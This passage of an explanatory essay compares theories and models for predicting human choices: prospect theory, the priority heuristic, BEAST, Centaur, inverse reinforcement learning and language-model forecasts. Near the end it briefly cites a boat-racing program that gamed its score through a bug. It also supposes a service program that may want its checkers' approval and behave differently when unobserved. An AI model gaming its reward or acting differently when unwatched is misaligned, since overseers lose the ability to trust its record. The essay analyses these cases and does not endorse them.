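| Expected value | 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, which is more than 3,000 | The gamble |
| Prospect theory | If 80 per cent gets a weight of 0.6, then 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400, which is less than 3,000 | The sure 3,000 |
| Priority heuristic | The minimums are 0 and 3,000, and a tenth of 4,000 is only 400 | The sure 3,000 |

(The prospect theory calculation treats value as proportional to money. Any weight below 0.75 would then give the same prediction, and the diminishing value of extra money makes the gamble less attractive still. The priority heuristic rounds 400 to 500, which makes no difference here.)

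Of the 95 people asked, 80 per cent chose a sure 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory can explain this if 3,000 is worth more than four-fifths as much to them as 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, which requires 3,000 to be worth less than four-fifths as much as 4,000. No set of utilities can therefore produce both majority choices.

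Prospect theory and the priority heuristic both predict the second choice too. In prospect theory, people give 20 and 25 per cent similar weights, so they choose the larger prize. In the priority heuristic, the minimums are both 0 and the chances of getting 0, 80 and 75 per cent, differ by only 5 points, so people choose the gamble with the highest payoff. The theories predict the same choices here but disagree about the cause. An experimenter could tell them apart by raising the chance of winning 4,000 in the first problem from 80 to 90 per cent. Prospect theory predicts that more people would then take the gamble. The priority heuristic predicts no change, because people would still decide on the minimums.

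### How the priority heuristic fared

Brandstätter and colleagues showed that the priority heuristic could reproduce several well-known departures from expected utility, all found in experiments that weren't designed to test it. In one experiment, most people preferred gamble A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A. The heuristic correctly predicted nine of the ten majority choices between these gambles. Prospect theory can't produce such a circle, because it gives each gamble a fixed value.

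*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder test, an open competition held in 2018. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems, then asked entrants to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. They drew all the problems from a single large set of possible gambles. Afterwards they compared several established theories on 48 of the new problems in which participants knew the odds and had not yet seen the results of their choices.

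| Model | Mean squared error | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.24 |
| Prospect theory with random variation | 0.0198 | 7.24 |
| Prospect theory without random variation | 0.1406 | 0.97 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the number of people one would have to observe for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. By this measure, the priority heuristic predicted less accurately than the choice of a single other person.

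The heuristic scored poorly partly because it predicts that everyone will choose the same option, while entrants had to predict the share choosing each. If 60 per cent of people choose an option, a forecast of 100 per cent has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 50 per cent has an error of 0.01. Prospect theory did far better when it allowed for people sometimes choosing the less valued option. The fairest comparison is therefore with the version without this random variation, which was still clearly ahead of the heuristic.

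Brandstätter and colleagues had also said that their rule was for difficult choices, not for choices between gambles with strikingly different expected values. A random set of problems probably includes some of these easy choices. But a forecaster who used the rule only for difficult choices would need another method for the easy ones, and a rule for deciding which choices are easy.

### BEAST

The most accurate model in the table, BEAST, stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. The Israeli psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues developed it for an earlier competition in 2015. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for choosing between two options. A person prefers A to B if:

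(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

The first term is the difference between the options' expected values, and the last, e, is random error. The second term comes from a small number of outcomes that the person imagines for each option and averages. The person imagines each outcome with one of four "sampling tools", using the same tool for both options. The table shows the four tools applied to the choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000.

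| Tool | How the person imagines an outcome | What the gamble yields |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | With the stated probabilities | 4,000 in 80 per cent of samples, otherwise 0 |
| Uniform | As if all outcomes were equally likely | 4,000 in half of samples, otherwise 0 |
| Contingent pessimism | As the worst that could happen | 0 |
| Sign | Only as a gain, a loss or neither | A gain no better than the sure one, or nothing |

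Suppose a woman uses the unbiased tool and imagines winning 4,000, which is 1,000 more than the sure amount, then uses the pessimistic tool and imagines getting nothing, which is 3,000 less. Across the two imagined outcomes, the gamble is on average 1,000 worse. Adding the 200 by which its expected value exceeds the sure amount leaves it 800 behind, so she takes the sure 3,000 unless random error reverses the result. If she had used the unbiased tool twice and imagined winning both times, the gamble would have come out 1,200 ahead. Simulating many such people gives the share expected to choose each option.

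The expected-value term is an ordinary belief-desire calculation for someone who wants money. But in the samples, how much a possible outcome counts depends on whether the person happens to imagine it and with which sampling tool. BEAST combines several rules with the expected-value calculation, so it isn't a single heuristic either.

Each biased tool would be sensible in some situation. Pessimism is wise if an opponent can influence the outcome, and ignoring the stated odds is wise if they are unreliable. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, say that BEAST assumes people doubt the descriptions they are given and rely on whatever worked in similar situations. This doubt sounds like a belief that the experimenter may be cheating, which an intentional model could include. But a person could have learned the habit of discounting descriptions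 from cheats and still follow it while fully trusting the experimenter, much as people avoided sugar labelled "cyanide" when they knew it was sugar.

### Who won, and on which gambles

Twenty teams entered models in the main part of the 2018 competition. The winner used a machine-learning method called gradient boosting, which builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team gave it the details of each gamble, BEAST's forecast and 13 features based on BEAST's psychological mechanisms. They later called the combination BEAST-GB. The winning model's equivalent number of observations was 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th, with 15.2.

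Plonsky and colleagues concluded that theory was vital for prediction. But entrants had a reason to favour this theory, BEAST. It had done well in 2015, and the organisers, who included some of its developers, had published a version as a baseline. The winner's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the machine learning had made fairly small adjustments.

In 2022 another large comparison, by He, Analytis and Bhatia, reached a different result. They tested 58 models on choices from 19 published data sets, and a version of prospect theory came first. They left out BEAST and other models that work by simulation, because such models are hard to fit. Agassi and Plonsky later repeated the analysis with BEAST included, after dropping four data sets in which they had found problems. The original BEAST did poorly on gambles with only gains. A more flexible version ranked tenth on those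 gambles and fifth on gambles that also involved losses.

The results depended on how the experimenters had chosen the gambles. The flexible version of BEAST beat all 58 models on the only two data sets made up entirely of randomly selected gambles. The original version did worst on gambles designed to show that the set of problems a person faces can change her choices. The results also depended on whether the models had data on other choices by the same person. Without such data, both versions of BEAST did about as well as the best model on gambles that involved losses.

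A forecaster who knows someone's past choices may therefore do better with prospect theory, and one who doesn't may do as well with BEAST. Neither set of gambles is a random sample of everyday decisions, so the contests can't show which model would predict those better.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

Psychological theory may have helped in 2018 because there was too little data for machine learning to predict well without it. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) addressed the shortage by first training a neural network on artificial choices generated by BEAST, then adjusting it using real ones. In 2021 Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues published results from a much larger dataset, choices13k, which contains people's choices in more than 13,000 problems. They trained a series of neural networks on it, some limited to the calculations that a particular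 theory allows and others free to find any pattern.

The least constrained network fitted the choices best, but a modified version of prospect theory performed as well, according to Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*. In this version, loss aversion and the weights people give to probabilities change with the gamble. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the result as a mixture of earlier theories that depends on details such as the largest and smallest payoffs.

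Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, asked whether the networks had learned about people in general or only about the online participants in choices13k. They tested networks trained on choices13k against laboratory choices from the 2015 competition, and networks trained on the laboratory choices against choices13k. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on problems held back from training.

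| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added guessing and noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Each network predicted its own kind of data best. The network trained on online choices predicted laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST did, although it had far more real choices to learn from. Online participants' choices were closer to an even split even when one gamble was clearly better, which suggested that some of them were guessing. Adding guesses and random error to the laboratory network removed more than half of the discrepancy. So the online network had partly learned how carelessly people answer online. That helps predict the choices of other online participants but could mislead anyone who took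 it for a fact about how people value money.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that BEAST-GB predicted choices in two large data sets more accurately than neural networks and dozens of psychological models. It also predicted choices in experimental settings it had not seen, more accurately than direct extrapolation from people's choices in other settings. Theory therefore remained useful even when there was plenty of data.

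### What averages hide

A model can correctly predict that 80 per cent of people will take the sure 3,000 without accounting for the different rules people follow.

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, looked for such rules in the choices of 686 people from the 2018 competition data. He took eight simple rules with no adjustable parameters and measured how well a few of them could account for each person's choices. Almost any set of choices will fit some rule some of the time, so he compared each person with simulated people who chose as BEAST predicts. About 53 per cent of the real people relied on a few rules significantly more than their simulated counterparts did.

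Three rules accounted for most of the difference. The first is to decide by the most striking contrast between payoffs, the second is to minimise the greatest possible regret over a missed payoff, and the third is to choose the option with the better most likely payoff. In the choice between a sure 3,000 and a probable 4,000, the first two rules favour the sure amount, because getting nothing instead of 3,000 is both the largest contrast and the largest possible regret. The third favours the gamble, because its most likely payoff is 4,000. The 20 per cent who took the gamble may have calculated its expected value or may have looked only at the most likely outcome.

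The extra reliance on rules was small, averaging 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was weaker in two other data sets. It also depended on which gambles people faced. When Seror allowed for this in a comparison with prospect theory, the share of people who differed significantly from the model fell from 62 to 23 per cent.

### Centaur

BEAST-GB predicts only choices between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a model with a much wider range. Marcel Binz and his colleagues built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written descriptions of psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. According to heise online's *Study*, the data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

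Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some kinds of task that were not in its training data. One model can therefore forecast behaviour in many different experiments without a separate theory for each. But most participants were from Western countries, and the data don't include their ages or social backgrounds, so it is unclear how well Centaur would predict other people's choices. Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that other researchers still needed to validate it.

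Centaur's success doesn't show whether people reason from beliefs and goals, follow heuristics or do something else, because nobody can read its method directly from the billions of numbers inside it. Its developers suggested using it to look for better theories. In one case they asked another language model to describe how people had chosen between products with several ratings, then turned the description into a formal model. This model fitted people's choices better than the three strategies the original experimenters had considered, but not as well as Centaur. The gap showed that the formal model still missed a pattern in people's choices.

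### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. An explanation has to identify something that produced or shaped the decision. Wang argues that the usual evidence for models like Centaur supports only claims about the first two. A system that predicts choices from statistical patterns could pass each prediction to a second system that writes a convincing reason. Together they would predict choices accurately and give plausible rationales, even if every reason was false.

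Suppose a language model correctly predicts that a man will refuse a gamble, and explains that he hates losses. Wang would first ask whether the claim is about losses in particular or about risk in general. An experimenter could then describe the same final amounts of money as gains to one group and as losses to another. If aversion to losses is the cause, the description should change people's choices in the way the explanation implies. Without such a test, the explanation is only a hypothesis, even if it sounds plausible. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment gave fluent reasons for choosing a face they had in fact rejected.

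The same problem affects simpler models. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a rule by which people find the biggest difference between two options, then choose the option that is better on that point. People who follow this rule never work out how much either option is worth, but in many situations, including the ultimatum game, their choices can look like those of people who do.

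Researchers can get more evidence by recording what people look at before they choose. Someone calculating the value of a gamble would be expected to look mostly back and forth between that gamble's payoffs and probabilities. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that people look from one gamble to the other about as often as they look between the parts of a single gamble, and that their searches tend to be brief. So theories in which people weight payoffs by their probabilities and add the results can predict choices well while being wrong about how people make them.

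An accurate forecast may also be hard to turn into an explanation. Reichman and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how people choose a car. Each feature, such as being electric or white, either counts or doesn't, and a person chooses the car if it has enough of the features that count. Such a checklist would be easy to understand, but with 50 features there are more than a thousand trillion possible checklists, and in the worst case no known method finds one that fits people's choices in a reasonable time. If each feature can instead have any weight, such as 0.37, a computer can quickly find weights that fit. Those weights may predict choices just as well without showing which features people consider.

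Erev and colleagues are less willing to excuse theories that predict badly. They note that citations of prospect theory have kept rising since the competitions, perhaps because researchers value the understanding it provides. But they doubt that understanding a model teaches anyone much about behaviour if its forecasts are consistently poor. They accept that a complicated winning program may teach little about psychology, and suggest contests that reward models people can understand from a one-page description.

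### How far the results apply

In the contests, people mostly chose between two gambles for small or imaginary sums and had no strong feelings about the outcome. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) moved a little closer to ordinary life by describing the options in words instead of numbers. The models include emotions such as regret and disappointment, but these are mainly emotions people expect to feel. BEAST has no term for whether the person choosing is frightened, hungry or angry. We can therefore learn little from its success about how to predict someone who kicks a door or refuses an insulting offer.

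Goals still help to predict people's choices. Erev and his colleagues gave expected value a large role in BEAST because choices correlate strongly with it. In most of these problems, knowing that people want money and understand the odds is a good start. The heuristics and biased samples improve the forecast mainly where people's choices depart from expected value.

### When a shortcut is rational

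A defender of intentional models can reply that heuristics are rational once the time and effort of thinking are counted. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* notes that comparing every feature of every option takes a lot of computation. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed this reply into resource-rational analysis, which judges a method of deciding by the expected value of the choices it leads to, minus a penalty for the time and computation it uses.

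Suppose a man wants as much money as possible on average and has to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. If he calculates, he takes the gamble, which is worth 3,200 on average. He could instead imagine a single outcome of the gamble, with the stated probabilities, and take it only if he imagines winning. He would then take it 80 per cent of the time and average 0.8 × 3,200 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 3,160. This shortcut gives him 40 less than calculating, so it is rational if he values the time and effort it saves at more than 40. If he used the priority heuristic, he would always take the sure amount here and get 200 less than by calculating.

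This makes Dennett's advice to revise downward from perfect rationality more precise, because it says which shortcuts to expect. It can also be wrong. People who wanted only money and used this shortcut would have taken the gamble about 80 per cent of the time, but in 1979 about 80 per cent of people refused it. A defender could add that they disliked risk, or that some other shortcut took even less effort. Either might be true, but a forecaster would have to measure people's goals and the effort of thinking first, then predict, for example, how much more carefully people will think when the prize is ten times as large.

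## 2016 to 2026: AI systems that infer what people want

Anyone who predicts choices from goals first has to find out what the goals are. AI researchers have the same problem when they build a program to do what its user wants. They can write the goal by hand, but it is easy to make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game but never finished the course, because a bug let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

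Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative to writing the goal down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for some outcomes and learns to behave in ways that earn more of it. The inverse method infers from a person's behaviour what reward the person seems to be pursuing. Dennett's predictor worked in the opposite direction, from desires to actions.

### What a diner's choices reveal

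People don't always choose what they like best, so researchers usually assume a noisy-rational model, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(a) ∝ exp(b × U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is its utility to them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing by the total for all the options gives the probabilities. The number b measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If b is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best.

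Suppose a diner can choose dessert or fruit, and chooses dessert 8 times in 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so if b is 1, exp(U(dessert) − U(fruit)) must equal 4. Dessert is then worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to him than fruit. If b were 2, a difference of about 0.69 would produce the same odds, so b can't be inferred from these choices.

Suppose that a craving, one of Loewenstein's visceral factors, adds 2 to the value of dessert whenever the trolley arrives. Without the craving, dessert is worth 1.39 − 2 = −0.61 compared with fruit, so his settled preference is fruit. Both readings give an 80 per cent chance of dessert at the next dinner, but the first implies that he would like a program to order dessert for him, and the second that he would like it to order fruit.

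Asking him to order in the afternoon, before he sees the trolley, might separate the two explanations. If the craving explains his choices, he should order dessert only about 35 per cent of the time. If he simply likes dessert, he should still order it 80 per cent of the time. Even if he mostly orders fruit, the experiment shows only that the trolley changes his choice. Someone could still argue that the afternoon order is the mistake, because he knows what he wants when the dessert is in front of him.

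### Goals and mistakes in the same record

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point. They imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to divide that behaviour into the person's goals and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. They showed that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the goal and simply produce the observed behaviour. For example, the diner who orders dessert could have climbing Everest as his main goal and a planner that pursues it very badly.

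The natural reply is that such explanations are contrived and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and found that this doesn't help. Three useless explanations are about as short as any can be:

| The diner's goal | How he pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He does what he does regardless |
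| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does at each moment | As badly as possible |

Any explanation of his behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain almost nothing else. The second explains his behaviour in the same way as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. A sensible explanation, such as that he prefers fruit but gives in to temptation, also has to specify how strong the temptation is and when he feels it, so it will probably be longer.

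Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. In the noisy-rational formula, reversing the signs of both b and U leaves every probability unchanged. A diner with a b of −1 tends to choose what he likes less, so if he dislikes dessert by 1.39, he will also take it 8 times in 10.

The claim that any goal fits any behaviour has a straightforward proof. The claims about simplicity are weaker because they depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the claims hold for any reasonable language, but nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". They only conjectured that sensible accounts are longer than useless ones. In support, they cited an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for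 goods. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The observer in the proof can already predict everything the person will do, so none of this prevents forecasting. It matters to someone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Without assumptions about how rational the person is, a program that pursues the goal it has inferred may fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible course of action would.

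People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Assuming that people rarely work against their own goals would be enough to rule out the diner with a negative b. If we measure other people's reasoning against our own, as Stich suggested, we would have many more such assumptions.

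### Building in known biases

One reply is to give the program a list of the mistakes people tend to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking accurately and still be wrong about what the smoker values. If it treats every departure from rationality as random noise, it will mistake a regular failure for a preference.

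Their program allowed for two kinds of error. One was false belief, as when someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The other was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gradually. If a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both rewards are thirty days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes she takes the $100 instead.

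In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her behaviour makes sense if she prefers the café but failed to foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would probably have gone to an identical shop that was nearer to her. Beth, who has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

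The program then received three episodes from one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. It gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A model without this bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54 per cent said she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split, but people who only counted her choices would have said doughnuts.

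The long route is the important evidence, because a liking for doughnuts can't explain why someone would go out of her way to avoid them. Similarly, if the diner asked for a table far from the trolley, that would be evidence that he prefers fruit. But the programmers had to decide in advance that temptation was a possible error, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Evans and colleagues also judged their program by whether it agreed with human observers, who may be wrong too. They listed finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

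A known bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole wherever the larger reward is, so an observer can't tell from her move which reward she values more. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads straight for the reward she prefers. But an observer who doesn't know she is over-optimistic may conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

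### Learning the biases instead

A program might instead learn people's biases from data, without anyone listing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this by training a program to imitate how a person plans, including any systematic errors. It sometimes inferred the person's goals better than a program that assumed the wrong bias. But a program can learn a method of planning only by approximating it, and the approximation reduced accuracy much more than learning the biases improved it. They concluded that programs would need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

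People's choices also change as they learn. A newcomer to a restaurant may order three dishes he dislikes before finding one he enjoys, and a program that treated all four orders as equally informative would misjudge his tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the goals of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version of the problem, the learner's choices settle into the best noisy-rational pattern. They proved that some inference methods have guarantees in such cases and that others cannot. The guarantees assume that the person improves, so they don't cover a smoker who regrets every cigarette for thirty years.

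### Asking people as well as watching them

The diner could also say what he wants. Some recent programs infer goals from what people say as well as what they do (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*). This is often the most practical remedy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies because speaking is a kind of behaviour. "I wish I'd had the fruit" is evidence about the diner's goals only if he usually knows what he wants and says so honestly.

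Those assumptions are reasonable but not always correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. However, Morris and colleagues found in studies of home rentals that people could report fairly accurately how much weight they had given to each feature.

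It is harder to decide whether to follow the preferences people state on reflection. Suppose the diner says at breakfast that he wants fruit tonight, eats dessert instead, and says the same the next morning. He is in a cold state both times, and his preference in that state isn't obviously the one to follow. The same question arises for the women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour. More data on what they said and when would help predict their requests, but it wouldn't settle which request expressed what they really wanted.

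### How people infer each other's preferences

People seem to use something like inverse reinforcement learning themselves. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of sweets. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing a bag with only X over a bag with four other sweets is strong evidence, while choosing X and three other sweets over a single sweet is weak evidence because almost anyone would do that.

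The psychologists compared these rankings with those of a program that modelled choice as noisy-rational and used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to infer preferences from choices. For example, suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with a 40 per cent chance of 2. If she chooses X when she could have had A or B, the chance that X is worth 2 to her rises to about 56 per cent. The program's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average rankings.

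Another group did the same task with electric shocks instead of sweets, ranking how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The correlation was lower (0.90 to 0.93), and the students agreed less with each other. For 21 of the 39 students in the analysis, a rule based on one feature of the choice, such as how many shocks the person had accepted, matched their rankings better than the noisy-rational program did. Some people may therefore use a heuristic to work out what others want, even if the average ranking looks like careful inference.

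Jern and colleagues also tested whether people expect others to be perfectly rational. Someone who always chose the best option would make the same choice every time, so seeing the choice again would add nothing. Participants thought repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference than a single choice, which makes sense if people sometimes choose a worse option by chance. "Noisily rational" therefore describes what people expect better than "rational" does.

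These participants knew only one or more of the person's choices between sweets or shocks. When Evans and colleagues showed people a detour past a doughnut shop, many explained it by temptation. People apparently assume at first that others choose what they like, but allow for a particular weakness if the situation suggests one.

### Language models and gambles

Liu and colleagues asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, expect people to be more rational than they really are. In April and May 2024 they tested how well five models inferred preferences from Jern's cards. They also asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambles from choices13k. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4o did on the gambles, with and without instructions to reason step by step before answering.

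| | Correlation with the option of highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| People | 0.48 | |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it nearly always predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value. People chose that gamble much less consistently. Reasoning improved the predictions, but it mainly captured the part of people's behaviour that calculating expected values would also have captured. Without reasoning, the predictions were erratic. The best explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers was that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

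Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may come from the main task, which asked the model to name the option one person would choose. A forecaster who always names the more popular option can look more rational than the people themselves. But the pattern was similar when the researchers asked for the percentage of people choosing each option. Some of the online participants were probably also guessing, as Thomas and colleagues found, which would lower the figure for people, but a forecaster has to predict those guesses too. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

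On Jern's cards, GPT-4o's step-by-step rankings correlated with people's rankings at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, they were closer to people's rankings than to the rational model's. So GPT-4o inferred other people's preferences much as people do, but was much worse at predicting what people would choose. This could easily mislead a user, because if a model explains a friend's behaviour as the user would, the explanation will sound right whether or not the friend chose that way.

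The result is about models from 2024, and people have since built much stronger ones. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality surveys. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained specially on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ. If half the players in a game give away $2 and half give away $8, predicting $5 for everyone gets the average right but misses the differences between players. The specially trained models reproduced this variety better but were often worse at predicting individuals.

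Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with gambles, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models still predict that people will maximise expected value. But they found that further training on varied behavioural data could improve predictions of individuals and of the whole group at once, which suggests that the problem comes partly from how models are trained.

### Guessing what others will guess

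Players who expect too much reasoning from others can lose a game in which several people each choose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) sets out the usual analysis. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. People usually stop after one or two steps, so someone who reasons all the way to 0 will usually lose. In an early experiment that used either a half or two-thirds of the average, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

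In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played versions of this game against opponents described to match the groups in earlier experiments. The models adjusted their numbers to the opponents but generally chose lower numbers than human players had, as if they expected the opponents to reason further.

None of the models recognised that choosing 0 can't lose when there are only two players, because the lower number always wins. People often miss this too. In an earlier experiment, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

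Studies disagree about whether language models reason further than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that programs built on language models took between zero and one step in this game, fewer than people do. Alekseenko and colleagues note that models also seemed less sophisticated than people in a different game, about requesting money. Language models may therefore not always overestimate how far people reason. Alekseenko and colleagues also point out that emotion can change how far people reason. In one experiment, angry players took fewer steps than a control group, while sadness made little difference. A model that assigns everyone the same depth of reasoning would miss this effect.

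### When a click counts as a preference

Social media companies infer what people want on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or spend at least two minutes on it. If the company treats engagement as a sign of what people want to see, it makes much the same assumption as an observer who thinks the diner's orders reveal his settled preference.

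In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and reported the emotions in each post, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. The table gives the difference in ratings between Twitter's selection and the most recent posts, in standard deviations.

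| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking therefore favoured angry posts, and among political posts it selected ones that users said they wanted less. But users slightly preferred its selection overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is a bad guide to what people want in general. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when posts were ranked this way than when they saw the most recent ones. The ranking apparently did predict people's behaviour, even for posts they said they would rather not see.

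Anger is a plausible reason for the difference. A user may reply to an infuriating post on impulse and later wish she hadn't seen it. But the audit didn't follow individual users to see whether anger caused their engagement. Some users may also value posts that make them angry, such as those about an injustice they want to fight, but be reluctant to say so in a survey.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing posts from the other political side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. So people may want, even on reflection, to hear less from their opponents, a preference that critics of social media might not welcome. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from. A company with millions could perhaps find civil posts from opponents that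 people would be glad to read.

A company that controls what people see can also change what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested defining manipulation as pushing someone into situations where their choices serve their own goals very badly. A restaurant that sent the dessert trolley round whenever a diner looked tired would fit this definition if he really prefers fruit, but would be giving good service if he prefers dessert. His orders alone can't show which he prefers.

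## 2021 to 2026: explaining AI systems by beliefs, goals and emotions

People also try to work out what AI systems want. Dennett recommended this for chess computers in 1971, and the method suited them because everyone knew their goal. A language model has no such obvious goal, and it is hard to say which desires it ought to have. Its developers may intend one thing and reward another, as happened with the boat-racing program.

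Dennett also held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. In 2021 some people interested in AI safety favoured defining an agent this way, to avoid arguing about whether a program was "really" one. One objection was that the predictions have succeeded only in circumstances people have already seen. Those who fear a catastrophe from AI expect a system that has behaved well so far to do something terrible in new circumstances, where past successes give little reason to trust a prediction. A defender can require an intentional model to predict well in new circumstances too, but our reason to expect that it will would have to come from how the system works or how its developers trained it.

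Suppose a customer-service program has answered a million questions politely, and somebody checked every answer. We could explain this record by saying that the program wants to help people, or that it wants approval from whoever checks its answers. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when nobody is checking, so the record can't show which is right.

### Judging one ability by another

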